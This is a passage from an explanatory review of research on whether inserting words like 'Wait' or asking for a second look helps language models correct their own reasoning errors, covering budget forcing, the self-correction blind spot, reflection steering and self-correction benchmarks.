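The gains were small, and the strongest model did not improve at all. Most answers stayed the same, much as Kang and colleagues found for unprompted reflection. DeepSeek-V3 often wrote something like "Let's re-check this" and then repeated its solution. In 86.7% of cases, its responses after the first and second "Wait" were identical. Wu tried to prevent this by raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. This reduced repetition, but most models also became less accurate.

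Wu's test differed slightly from the original method, which changes the next token during generation. Wu used these four models through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model that someone else runs. Wu added "Wait" to the model's output and sent the whole conversation back.

Later studies have tried budget forcing in more settings, also with mixed results. Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tested it on different model families, on models without reasoning training and with other keywords in *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, a blog post for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference. They report that it helps in some cases but not in others.

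*SkillFactory* (2025), a paper on training models to retry and check their answers, tested three models on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. Forced continuation raised their accuracy by 1.2, 4.7 and 5.3 points. On a task involving acronyms, one model gained 1.9 points and the other two lost 2.3 and 0.2. Part of the benefit came from breaking models out of repetitive loops, though in s1 too many "Wait"s caused such loops. The first attempt had a limit of 4,096 tokens and the continuation could run to 8,192, so some of the gain may come from the higher limit.

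*Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) applied the method outside mathematics and puzzles. The software replaced a model's next token with "wait" only the first time the model was about to stop reasoning. The translations consistently got worse. This may be partly because a translation has no single answer that a second calculation could confirm.

The method also can't restore reasoning ability that a model has lost. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. They cut off each attempt at about 4,000 tokens. The trained model did much better than the original within that limit, but it kept its answers short even when it was allowed more tokens. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, its accuracy on AIME problems was about 30 points below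 the original's.

To test whether the trained model had merely learned to stop too soon, the researchers removed its final answer, added "Wait" and let it continue, up to four times. If stopping too soon were the only problem, this should have helped the model catch up. With the 64,000-token limit, AIME accuracy did not change, while scores rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 points on a programming test. The researchers conclude that training had compressed the reasoning itself.

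Cutting reasoning short helped far more than inserting "Wait" in these experiments. The original model often reached the 4,000-token limit while still reasoning and gave no answer. Forcing it to answer at that point raised accuracy by 8.9 points on AIME and 56.2 points on GPQA.

### Training a better word than "Wait"

If "Wait" helps because of what the model tends to write after it, a different token might do better. In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) added a new token to a model's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the vector that represents the token. They started the embedding at the same values as "Wait", then adjusted it by reinforcement learning on 40,000 mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers and use of the required format. Training took about five days per model on eight specialised processors.

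Otherwise the procedure was ordinary budget forcing, with the new token in place of "Wait". In the comparison the researchers highlight, it improved GSM8K accuracy by 4.2 points, against 1.3 for a fixed word. The gains were larger in some other settings. These are their results for three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on that larger model's output), with up to three continuations:

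| Model | Test | No continuation | "Wait" | Learned token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | GSM8K | 78.1% | 80.1% | 83.7% |
| | MATH500 | 79.9% | 81.2% | 82.5% |
| | AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.9% | 24.1% |
| Qwen 7B | GSM8K | 88.8% | 91.7% | 94.9% |
| | MATH500 | 89.4% | 92.2% | 92.9% |
| | AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 47.2% | 46.8% |
| Llama 8B | GSM8K | 78.4% | 84.9% | 93.8% |
| | MATH500 | 79.6% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
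| | AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 38.4% | 41.3% |

Ringel and colleagues generated several answers to every question, including 64 for each AIME problem, so their results are better evidence for "Wait" than the original experiment. "Wait" raised accuracy on GSM8K and MATH500 for all three models. It also added two to three points on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Only the Llama model clearly improved on AIME 2024, and none did on AIME 2025. The learned token mostly helped where "Wait" already helped, so a developer can try "Wait" first to judge whether training a token is worthwhile.

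The experiment also included the instruction "Critique your previous step and try again", a far more explicit request for reflection than "Wait" or "Hmm". On GSM8K, this instruction made little difference to accuracy or slightly lowered it.

On GSM8K, the learned token helped the smallest model more often than it hurt. In 7% of cases the model was right only with the token, and in 2% it was right only with no continuation.

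The scores depended heavily on how the researchers marked the answers. Benchmarks often use a program that looks for the final answer in a set format and marks anything else wrong. By that method, "Wait" lowered the smallest model's GSM8K score from 66.0% to 62.9%, while the learned token raised it to 80.9%. Ringel and colleagues then had another model check the answers that the program couldn't read. The same responses scored 78.1% without a continuation, 80.1% with "Wait" and 83.7% with the learned token. So "Wait" made the model more accurate but worse at following the format, and most of the learned token's apparent advantage came from formatting. Other studies of budget forcing that rely on strict answer formats could contain the same error.

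### Accuracy that rises and then falls

All these tests used at most seven continuations. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used many more with the same three distilled models, adding "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop. Accuracy on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024 first rose and then fell in every case.

The smallest model scored 82.2% on GSM8K when it stopped by itself, after an average of 385 tokens. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% at about 1,100 tokens, then dropped to 70.3% at about 16,000. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy rose about 1.5 points from 83.2%, then fell to 78.3%.

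Ghosal and colleagues argue that even the early gains are largely an illusion. In their view, "Wait" makes the model's answers more varied without improving its reasoning. They illustrate this with a simple model in which answers are points on a line, spread around an average, and the reward is highest at one point and falls off on both sides. Let d be the distance between the average answer and the best one, and let v be the variance of the answers plus the variance of the reward curve. The expected reward is then

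e^(−d²/2v) / √(2πv).

This expression is largest when v = d². If the average answer is far from the best one, spreading the answers out brings more of them near the best and raises the expected reward. Past v = d², too many answers land far from the best one, so if v starts above d², any further spread lowers the expected reward.

Researchers tested the idea by sampling several final answers after each "Wait" and measuring the entropy of those answers. On GSM8K, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as the reasoning grew from 385 to about 6,100 tokens. On MATH500, it rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy was improving, and had reached 3.0 by the time accuracy had fallen.

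The entropy figures fit the decline well, since a model that gives many different answers to the same question can't be right most of the time. They explain the early gains less convincingly. Each GSM8K problem has a specific number as its answer, which random guessing would almost never produce. For accuracy to rise from 82.2% to 87.3%, the model's new answers had to be right far more often than chance, so some of the added reasoning must have been useful.

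*Thinking Long, but Short* (Metel, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also reports lost accuracy and instability as forced reasoning gets longer. Its method, Min-Seek, changes how the software stores earlier reasoning and renumbers its positions before each new thought. Min-Seek kept accuracy more stable over a wide range of forced continuations, which suggests that part of the decline comes from how models handle very long text rather than from reconsidering itself.

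Ghosal and colleagues tested no model larger than eight billion parameters. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) provides some evidence from two larger DeepSeek models, which were forced to keep reasoning until they reached a token limit or their certainty in an answer was high enough. Accuracy stayed about the same for the 14-billion-parameter model and sometimes fell for the 70-billion-parameter one. So being larger doesn't necessarily keep unnecessary reasoning from reducing a model's accuracy.

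### Who can use the method

Budget forcing requires control over the model's partial output. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, has that control. The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI models cheaply, describes how common software for these models can also end the reasoning once it reaches a set length. To use the learned token, the developer must also train the new embedding and add it to the model's vocabulary.

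Most closed services don't let customers edit a model's unfinished reasoning, but they may offer a setting for how much the model should reason. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive bias in language models, used one such setting for seven models through a single gateway. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 reasoning model, kept reasoning even with a budget of zero. Where the setting works, customers can request more reasoning but can't choose the word that prolongs it or where that word appears.

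Asking for longer reasoning in the prompt works less well than budget forcing. When Muennighoff and colleagues gave s1 a token limit in the prompt, its output stayed within the limit in only 40% of test runs, and its best AIME score was 40.0%, compared with 56.7% with budget forcing. Zavidnyi and colleagues found that models not trained on such instructions largely ignore them.

Users can still ask a model for another round of thinking after it has answered. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025), extra rounds with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed Google model, slightly improved results on problems at the third and fourth of five difficulty levels, but brought no improvement or a loss on the hardest.

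## Why can a single word make a model correct itself?

"Wait" contains no information about the problem a model is solving, so it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. It could still help a model that is able to fix its mistake but doesn't start doing so. Tsui built a benchmark to test this explanation. The results support it for errors an experimenter plants in a model's answer, but much less clearly for errors models make themselves.

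### The same error in two places

Like the earlier 1 + 1 example, each item in the benchmark has two versions. One puts a wrong answer in the user's message, and the other puts the same wrong answer in the model's own reply, which the model then continues. If a model reaches the right answer only when the error is in the user's message, a lack of knowledge can't explain its failure in the other version.

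The measure of this difference is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy on own error / accuracy on user's error),

where accuracy is the share of items on which the model ends up with the right answer. Suppose a model recovers from 20% of the errors in its own reply and from 80% of the same errors in the user's message. Its blind spot is 1 − 0.20/0.80 = 0.75. A blind spot of zero means that the position of the error makes no difference, and a negative one means that the model does better with errors in its own reply.

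The benchmark has three sets of items. One contains 286 trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A. For another, GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake into each of 1,313 worked solutions to GSM8K problems. The hardest contains 448 mathematical solutions in which a language model had made a mistake on its own.

Tsui tested 14 open models that either had no reasoning training or had their thinking mode switched off. The average blind spot was 64.5%, but the models varied widely. Llama 4 Scout recovered from 97.6% of the trivial errors in its own reply, and Qwen3-14B from 0.4%. On logic puzzles and object-tracking tasks, four of the models averaged a blind spot of 62.8%. Two closed models from Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, had blind spots of 52.5% and 41.4%.

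The blind spot is a ratio, so a large one doesn't always mean a model has much unused ability. On the hardest set, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 2.0% of the errors in its own reply and 18.1% of those in the user's message. That gives a blind spot of 0.89, but even without the blind spot, the model would have failed on more than 80% of the items.

### What "Wait" changes

When Tsui appended "Wait" to the wrong answer in the model's reply, the average blind spot fell by 89.3%, which leaves about 7%. "But" and "However" also helped. The table gives average accuracy over the 14 models:

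| Where the error was | Trivial questions | Altered GSM8K solutions | Genuine model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reply | 49.9% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Model's reply, then "However" | 89.7% | 60.2% | 43.8% |
| Model's reply, then "But" | 92.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Model's reply, then "Wait" | 95.7% | 79.6% | 50.4% |
| User's message | 91.0% | 88.1% | 62.0% |

Appending "Wait" also closed most of the gap between ordinary and reasoning models on this benchmark. With thinking switched off, Qwen3-32B had an average accuracy of 0.045 on errors in its own reply. Appending "Wait" raised this to 0.793, compared with 0.894 when thinking was on. DeepSeek-V3 rose from 0.567 to 0.902, close to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's 0.908. Every item begins with an inserted error, so these results don't show that the models are equally good at solving problems from the start.

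Part of the effect may come from making the model continue. After a complete but wrong answer, a model can end its turn, and any added word prevents that. The benchmark compares "Wait" only with other words that suggest a change of course, and a neutral word such as "Next" would have been a useful control. The s1 experiments suggest that the word matters, since forcing that model to continue without an added word lowered its accuracy.

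The word also has limits when the bad text extends beyond a single answer. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) planted unhelpful passages in the reasoning of models trained to reason. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after the two most damaging kinds, incorrect and completely misdirected reasoning, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level. Telling the models in the prompt to find and correct mistakes made almost no difference.

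### Two routes to a correction

To find out why the position of an error matters, Tsui looked inside two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The experiment records the model's internal vector h at the last token of the error, once with the error in the model's reply and once with it in the user's message. Averaging the difference over N items gives

d = (1/N) Σ (h_own − h_user).

Since the text is the same in both cases, d mainly represents whose turn the text is in. Tsui calls it the conversational-role direction. Subtracting a multiple of d while the model processes an error in its own reply moves the vector towards the value it would have if the user had written the error.

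This kind of intervention, called activation steering, changes the model's calculations without changing any text. Tsui applied it at one layer and one token. On the altered GSM8K solutions, Llama's accuracy rose from 1.9% to 25.8% at a strength of three and to 31.4% at a strength of five. Qwen's rose from 19.0% to 31.4% and 60.8% at the same strengths. A random direction of the same length had almost no effect on these items, and steering in the opposite direction at a strength of three lowered accuracy in both models.

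A direction computed from the GSM8K items also worked on the hardest set, so it isn't specific to one kind of problem. Steering did no better than the controls only for Qwen on the trivial questions, where there was little blind spot to remove. At a strength of five, steering was too strong, and Llama sometimes wrote the marker for a new turn before correcting the error, as if its own answer were a message to reply to.

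These results are good evidence that the model's representation of turns affects whether it corrects an error, but they don't show that a model recognises its own writing. An error in the user's message also comes at the end of a finished turn and calls for a reply, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of authorship. Even with the strongest steering, accuracy on the GSM8K items stayed well below the 65.2% for Llama and 89.5% for Qwen measured when the error was in the user's message.

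"Wait" seems to work differently. Tsui measured how far the word moves the internal vector along d, expressed as an equivalent steering strength. The shift averaged 0.09 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen, in the direction that favours correction. Steering Llama at a strength of 1, more than ten times as much, raised its accuracy on the GSM8K items to only 3.4%. Most of the effect of "Wait" must therefore come from something other than this shift, at least at this layer.

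The word probably prompts a correction because it often comes before one in the text the models learned from, which makes a correction a likely continuation. Tsui suggests this but doesn't test it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that starting a reply with "Wait a minute" can make models object more often to users' false statements. Those errors are already in the user's turn, so the phrase can't be helping by making the model treat its own text as someone else's. This fits the idea that the word can also prompt corrections in another way.

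### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, July 2026) proposes one mathematical explanation for both the blind spot and the effect of "Wait". It treats an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal vector hₜ and follows it from token to token. At each step, the Jacobian Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how a small change in one vector changes the next. F is the product of these Jacobians, and its spectral radius ρ is the size of its largest eigenvalue. When F is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out if ρ is below 1, and some grow if ρ is above 1. The paper's main theorem is that a model has a blind spot if and only if ρ ≥ 1.

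Another theorem gives a condition for when a word triggers correction. Let κ be the size of the change that the word makes to the vector, divided by the sum of that change and the vector's original size. The word works, according to the theorem, if and only if

κ > (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ).

Petrova and Vejsiu put κ for "Wait" at about 0.243, well above the threshold of 0.026 for ρ = 0.95. But their main theorem implies that a model with ρ = 0.95 has no blind spot to remove. Where ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word that changes the vector would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in this range, which includes the two ordinary text models in their experiments, with ρ values of 1.22 and 1.31.

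The proofs also have serious gaps. The derivation brings the largest eigenvalue below 1 only if κ is smaller than the threshold, but the theorem requires κ to be larger. The proof of the main theorem assumes that a user's error enters as fixed text while the model's own error is a disturbance in its vectors. In Tsui's experiment, however, both errors are fixed text that the experimenter inserted.

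The paper's measurements are also inconsistent. It reports an average blind spot of 64.5% for four text models without any intervention, but its individual results for those models are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. The theory doesn't explain why "Wait" works, and the steering experiments are still much better evidence.

### Where the habit of correcting comes from

Tsui traces the blind spot to fine-tuning data. People who write answers for this data usually leave out their false starts, so a model sees few answers that go wrong and then recover. In five ordinary fine-tuning datasets, the median example contained no correction words such as "Wait", "However" or "Hmm". In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170 words per example. Reasoning examples are much longer, so these counts exaggerate the difference in how often the words appear.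 One small reasoning dataset, s1K-1.1 from the team behind budget forcing, was an exception, with a median of zero.

A training experiment gives stronger evidence. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning traces containing errors and corrections, over 98% of them from outside mathematics. The average blind spot fell by 76.0%:

| Items | Own error: before | After | User's error: before | After | Blind spot: before | After |
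|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 13.6% | 61.9% | 79.7% | 67.8% | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| Altered GSM8K solutions | 1.9% | 36.3% | 65.2% | 55.6% | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Genuine model errors | 2.0% | 23.2% | 18.1% | 29.5% | 0.89 | 0.21 |

Accuracy on errors in the user's message fell on two of the three sets, which made the blind spot look smaller. The final blind spots would have been 0.22 on the trivial questions and 0.44 on the GSM8K items with the original accuracy in the denominator. Most of the improvement is still real, because accuracy on the model's own errors rose sharply on all three sets.

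*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines where models get the word "wait". It covers 18 cases where developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model that hardly ever wrote the word. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but only one of the 18 models began to use "wait" regularly. After fine-tuning on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 models picked it up. In OLMo-3, a model whose developers have released every training stage, use of "wait" rose from 0.04 to 4.03 per 1,000 tokens during a stage that included such traces.

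So the word "wait" usually comes from training data, but a model can improve greatly without it. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues used 512 examples to teach a small model to write "wait", then trained it by reinforcement learning. The model stopped using the word, and its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%.

Other training experiments suggest that models learn to write text that looks like a correction more easily than they learn to fix their errors. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, put artificial errors into reasoning and trained models to recognise and fix them. This didn't significantly improve performance even on simple tasks. The models' own errors differed from the artificial ones, and a model that caught its mistake often repeated it. Kang and colleagues varied how many of their training examples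 contained a reflection that turned a wrong answer into a right one. More such examples did not make the trained models more likely to fix a wrong answer.

These findings don't contradict Tsui's result, because that experiment tested the fine-tuned model on planted errors, many of which it could already fix. A model's own mistakes are more likely to involve knowledge it lacks.

### Errors that models make themselves

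Tsui also tested mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, measuring how many a model fixed when the same text appeared in the user's message. The share ranged from 4.3% to 10.8%, depending on the model and the source of the errors. The blind-spot formula is useless for these mistakes because accuracy on the model's own errors is zero by definition, so the blind spot is 1 whenever the model can fix any of them in the user's message.

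That is a lower bound on how many errors the models had the knowledge to fix, since they might have fixed more with a different prompt. But it is much lower than the 64.5% figure suggests on its own. Changing whose turn the text belonged to left around nine in ten of these errors or more uncorrected. Tsui accepts that the 64.5% figure depends on the benchmark's design and doesn't estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in real use.

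This matters for methods that rely on the blind spot. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) has a model review its work in a fresh session, on the hypothesis that the model will then treat the work as someone else's. The paper doesn't measure the blind spot directly. A fresh review may help for other reasons, but the results for natural errors suggest that treating the work as someone else's would, by itself, fix only a small share of them.

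The benchmark tests "Wait" only on answers that the experimenter knew to be wrong, not on these natural errors.

### Does "Wait" damage correct answers?

*Self-Correction Bench* doesn't measure the net effect of appending "Wait", because Tsui never appended it to a correct answer. In the formula for the net effect of reflection, ρ (not the spectral radius) is the share of wrong answers that reflection corrects, and δ is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. The benchmark measures something like ρ, but not δ.

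A model can do well on this test by changing its answer without checking anything. Of the 286 trivial questions, 142 ask which of two numbers is larger or smaller, and the planted answer is always wrong. A model that switched to the other number whenever it saw "Wait" would get all 142 right, but the same habit would make it get all 142 wrong if the planted answers were correct. This matters less for the longer mathematical problems, where rejecting one answer doesn't reveal the right one.

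Kou and colleagues inserted either "Wait," or the neutral word "Next," after correct steps, but the results were inconclusive. In the final version of OLMo-3 trained directly by reinforcement learning, a language model acting as judge found a revision rate about 15 percentage points higher after "Wait," than after "Next." But the judge often disagreed with human experts about what counted as a revision. A program that looked for changed values found no difference between the words. Another model checked 50 of the changes the program had flagged and confirmed only five.

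The evidence of harm is clearer for reflection in general. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) examined 1,132 cases in which a model wrote its own cue to reconsider, such as "Wait", while answering questions about audio recordings. The model then corrected 99 wrong answers and changed 56 right ones to wrong. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) found that reflection tended to be harmful on questions that a model reliably answers correctly at the first attempt.

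A "Wait" that a model writes itself is some evidence of an error, unlike an inserted one. In another test, Kou and colleagues gave the same OLMo-3 model pairs of partial solutions, one correct and one with an arithmetic error. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences after 73.7% of the errors and after 25.4% of the correct versions. If 100 out of 1,000 steps were wrong, "wait" would follow about 74 of the wrong steps and 229 of the 900 correct ones, so only about a quarter of its uses would follow an error.

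### Turning reflection up or down

Researchers have also looked for directions that represent reflection itself, rather than whose turn it is. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took a model's internal vectors just before it wrote "wait" and compared them with vectors at similar tokens, such as full stops, where no reflection followed. The difference between the two averages is their reflection vector v. During generation, they replace the vector h at one layer with

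h′ = h + α(h·v)v,

where a positive α increases reflection and a negative one reduces it.

The same kind of separation between vectors appears in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a pretrained model that reflected in only 0.6% of its own solutions. When it continued a DeepSeek model's reasoning, cut off just before a reflection, the share rose to 18.6%. This suggests that fine-tuning partly brings out an existing tendency, although the model may also have been imitating the DeepSeek text's style.

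On MATH500, increasing reflection through the vector worked better than appending "wait":

| Model | No intervention | Appended "wait" | Steered towards reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 84.1% | 85.5% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7B | 92.7% | 93.1% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 27.5% | 29.6% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 44.8% | 46.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 44.0% | 40.1% | 57.7% |

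The large gains are all in models without reasoning training, and some of those gains may not come from better reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, where each question has four options, the smaller Qwen2.5 model scored 5.7% without intervention. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the scoring program probably failed to extract many of the answers. Steering could raise scores partly by making answers easier to extract, as happened with the learned token that Ringel and colleagues tested. For the 7B reasoning model, steering raised the MATH500 score by less than a point and made answers two and a half times as long.

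By contrast, *Unveiling the Latent Directions of Reflection in Large Language Models* (2025) found that explicit instructions to reflect worked better than steering towards reflection, and that suppressing reflection was easier than inducing it. It isn't clear how these steering directions relate to the second route in Tsui's study. Zhu and colleagues showed that their vector differs substantially from the embedding of "wait", but they did not show whether appending the word moves the model's activations along that vector.

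Suppression could save computation if much of a model's reflection is unnecessary, but it can remove useful reasoning as well. One method, *ReflCtrl* (2025), cut the number of tokens in reflective steps by 75–85% on GSM8K, and those in other steps by 34–44%. Hu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection Steering*, argue that a simple difference between averages mixes reflection with general reasoning. They filter out noise and then remove the part of the direction that reflective and ordinary reasoning have in common. With the resulting unit vector d, they calculate

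h′ = h − (1 − α)(d·h)d.

Setting α = 1 changes nothing, and setting α = 0 removes the component along d. With α = 0.7, Qwen3-30B-A3B used 21.8% fewer reasoning tokens on MATH500, and its accuracy barely changed, from 95.1% to 94.9%. On GPQA Diamond it used 21.0% fewer, but accuracy fell from 71.9% to 70.4%. Across three models and both tests, token use fell by an average of 16.9%.

In a separate GPQA run, skipping the step that removes the shared part more than doubled the saving, to 43.4%, but accuracy was 3.5 points lower than with the full method. Completely removing even the filtered direction (α = 0) lowered accuracy to 93.5% on MATH500 and 68.9% on GPQA Diamond, so at least some of what the method suppressed had been useful.

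## Does a second look help when nothing has signalled a mistake?

A developer can ask a model to review every answer it gives, right or wrong. In 2023, this usually made answers to reasoning questions worse, because models changed more right answers to wrong ones than the reverse. Later training reduced the harm and produced some gains. Reasoning models now reconsider without being asked, but they mostly confirm the answer they already have.

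### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues (ICLR 2024) had each model answer a question, review its answer and write feedback, then answer again with the feedback in its context. They had it repeat the review and the new answer once. The questions came from GSM8K, CommonSenseQA and HotpotQA, and the models had to answer the HotpotQA questions from memory.

GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. To save money, the researchers gave the other models a random 200 questions from each set. The HotpotQA test set had only 100 questions. In the oracle condition, the model revised only answers that didn't match the answer key.

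| Model | Test | First answer | One review | Two reviews | Up to two reviews, with answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
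| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | – |
| | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | – |
| Llama-2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |
| | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | – |

Without the answer key, no review raised accuracy above that of the first answer, but the size of the loss varied a lot. After two reviews, Llama-2 had 51 fewer right answers on GSM8K. GPT-4-Turbo, the most robust model in the test, had only three fewer, which could easily be chance, so for this model reviewing was more a waste of computation than a serious harm.

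The wording of the request may explain part of the loss of accuracy. One prompt for GPT-3.5 told it to review its answer and "find problems", which implies that there are some. But Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 a more neutral prompt, which said that an answer might be right or wrong, and also tried two other wordings on them. With the mildest, which asked the model to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo lost one right answer on each test after two reviews, while Llama-2 still fell to 41.5% on GSM8K and 43.0% on CommonSenseQA. None of the wordings improved either model's accuracy.

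*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replied that self-correction works with unbiased prompts and a temperature of zero, at which a model always picks the most likely token. Those conditions can't be sufficient in general, because Huang and colleagues used a temperature of zero for both GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2.

### Right answers spoiled and wrong answers repaired

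GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than to correct a wrong one. With the answer key, the reviews corrected about 111 wrong answers. If they corrected no more than that without the key, they must have made between 16 and 127 right answers wrong, since the net loss was 16.

On CommonSenseQA, the same reasoning implies that GPT-3.5 corrected at most 170 wrong answers and changed between 415 and 585 right answers to wrong ones. It had started with about 925 right answers, so it lost roughly half of them on review. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this test often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them.

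In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve the MATH500 problems. After each solution, they told the model that it might have made an error and asked for a rewrite. It corrected 23 of its 237 wrong answers but changed 79 of its 263 right answers to wrong ones, so accuracy fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

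Two of GPT-3.5's answers illustrate such changes. In one problem, Christina invites 16 friends to a party and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, because a quarter of them won't come. GPT-3.5 subtracted the absent quarter and then multiplied by 0.75, accounting for the absences twice. When it reviewed its answer, it caught the mistake and corrected the cost from $18 to $24. In the other problem, it correctly calculated that Terry would spend $75 on yogurt in 30 days, but on review it falsely claimed to have made a mistake and replaced the answer with a wrong one. Both reviews began by admitting an error in nearly the same words, so a reader couldn't tell from the admission whether the original answer was wrong.

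Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably judge whether their reasoning is right. They add that a well-trained model with a good prompt should give its best answer the first time. A request for review adds no information about the problem, but it changes the text the model predicts from, which may lead the model away from that answer.

They limit this conclusion to reasoning. Models can often recognise an inappropriate response, for example, so reviewing may work better for safety or style.

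### Where the earlier successes came from

Huang and colleagues traced several reported successes to answer keys and weak first prompts. In an earlier version of their paper, they also compared self-correction with random guessing on CommonSenseQA, using the answer key to decide when to stop in both cases. After two rounds, GPT-4's self-correction reached 85.5% accuracy, while replacing its wrong answers with random guesses would have reached 91.0%. GPT-4 did worse than chance at choosing a new answer after the key had marked one wrong, perhaps because it often returned to an option it had already tried.

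Kamoi and colleagues checked the wider literature up to May 2024 for the same two problems. They found no major study that avoided both and still showed that prompting alone made self-correction work on general tasks.

Some of the first prompts had more serious faults than brevity. Self-Refine's prompts for first answers included examples with the wrong labels for the task, while its revision prompts were appropriate. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for making models less harmful, had a model revise its harmful responses, but the first prompt had not asked it to avoid harm. The revisions therefore show that a model can make a response safer, but not that revision works better than including a safety reminder in the first prompt.

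Kamoi and colleagues allow exceptions for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question. Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) uses this method to replace one hard judgement with several easy ones. In the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers to make 24, simple arithmetic shows whether a solution works.

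A model may not benefit from a second look even when its output is easy to check in principle. Kamoi and colleagues count writing a text that contains a given set of words as a suitable task, since a program can check for the words. But once Huang and colleagues had improved the first prompt for this kind of task, self-correction lowered the score.

More favourable results came from Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, who compared 11 correction methods across a range of models, with about 100 questions from each of seven datasets. Averaged over the models, the methods that used no outside information gave very different results:

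| Method | CommonSenseQA | GPQA | GSM8K | AQUA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt, one answer | 80.0% | 18.6% | 86.5% | 61.2% | 75.1% |
| Step-by-step prompt, one answer | 78.0% | 16.5% | 92.0% | 60.2% | 72.6% |
| RCI | 76.3% | 20.0% | 87.0% | 67.1% | 74.9% |
| CoVe | 78.5% | 37.4% | 92.2% | 71.1% | 79.3% |
| Self-Refine | 81.1% | 40.7% | 91.7% | 69.5% | 81.8% |
| Reflexion without tools | 63.9% | 19.3% | 67.6% | 48.3% | 65.0% |

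The most striking gain, on GPQA, is the least convincing, because the first score of 18.6% is below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the prompt or the marking. On GSM8K, the gains almost disappear when compared with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning. On MATH and on AQUA, a set of algebra questions, Self-Refine and CoVe beat both single-answer prompts by at least four points. These are the best results for prompting alone, and they suggest that the 2023 conclusion was too broad. But the GSM8K score fell by 19 points with Reflexion without tools, so a developer can't assume that a review procedure is harmless.

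### Training a model to improve its second attempt

If models review badly because nobody has taught them how, training might help. The obvious way to train them is to fine-tune on examples of mistakes followed by corrections. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash's own solutions and found two problems.

The first problem is that the model learns to correct old mistakes rather than the ones it now makes. As training went on, it got better at correcting a fixed set of first attempts by the original model, but worse at correcting its own new ones. The second problem is that it can learn to leave its answer unchanged. One version trained on wrong-to-right and right-to-right examples scored 55.0% on both attempts because it didn't correct any wrong answers or change any right answers to wrong ones.

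Ordinary reinforcement learning lets the model practise on its current mistakes, but gives it little incentive to learn how to revise. The model can earn a full reward on the training problems by getting the answer right the first time and repeating it.

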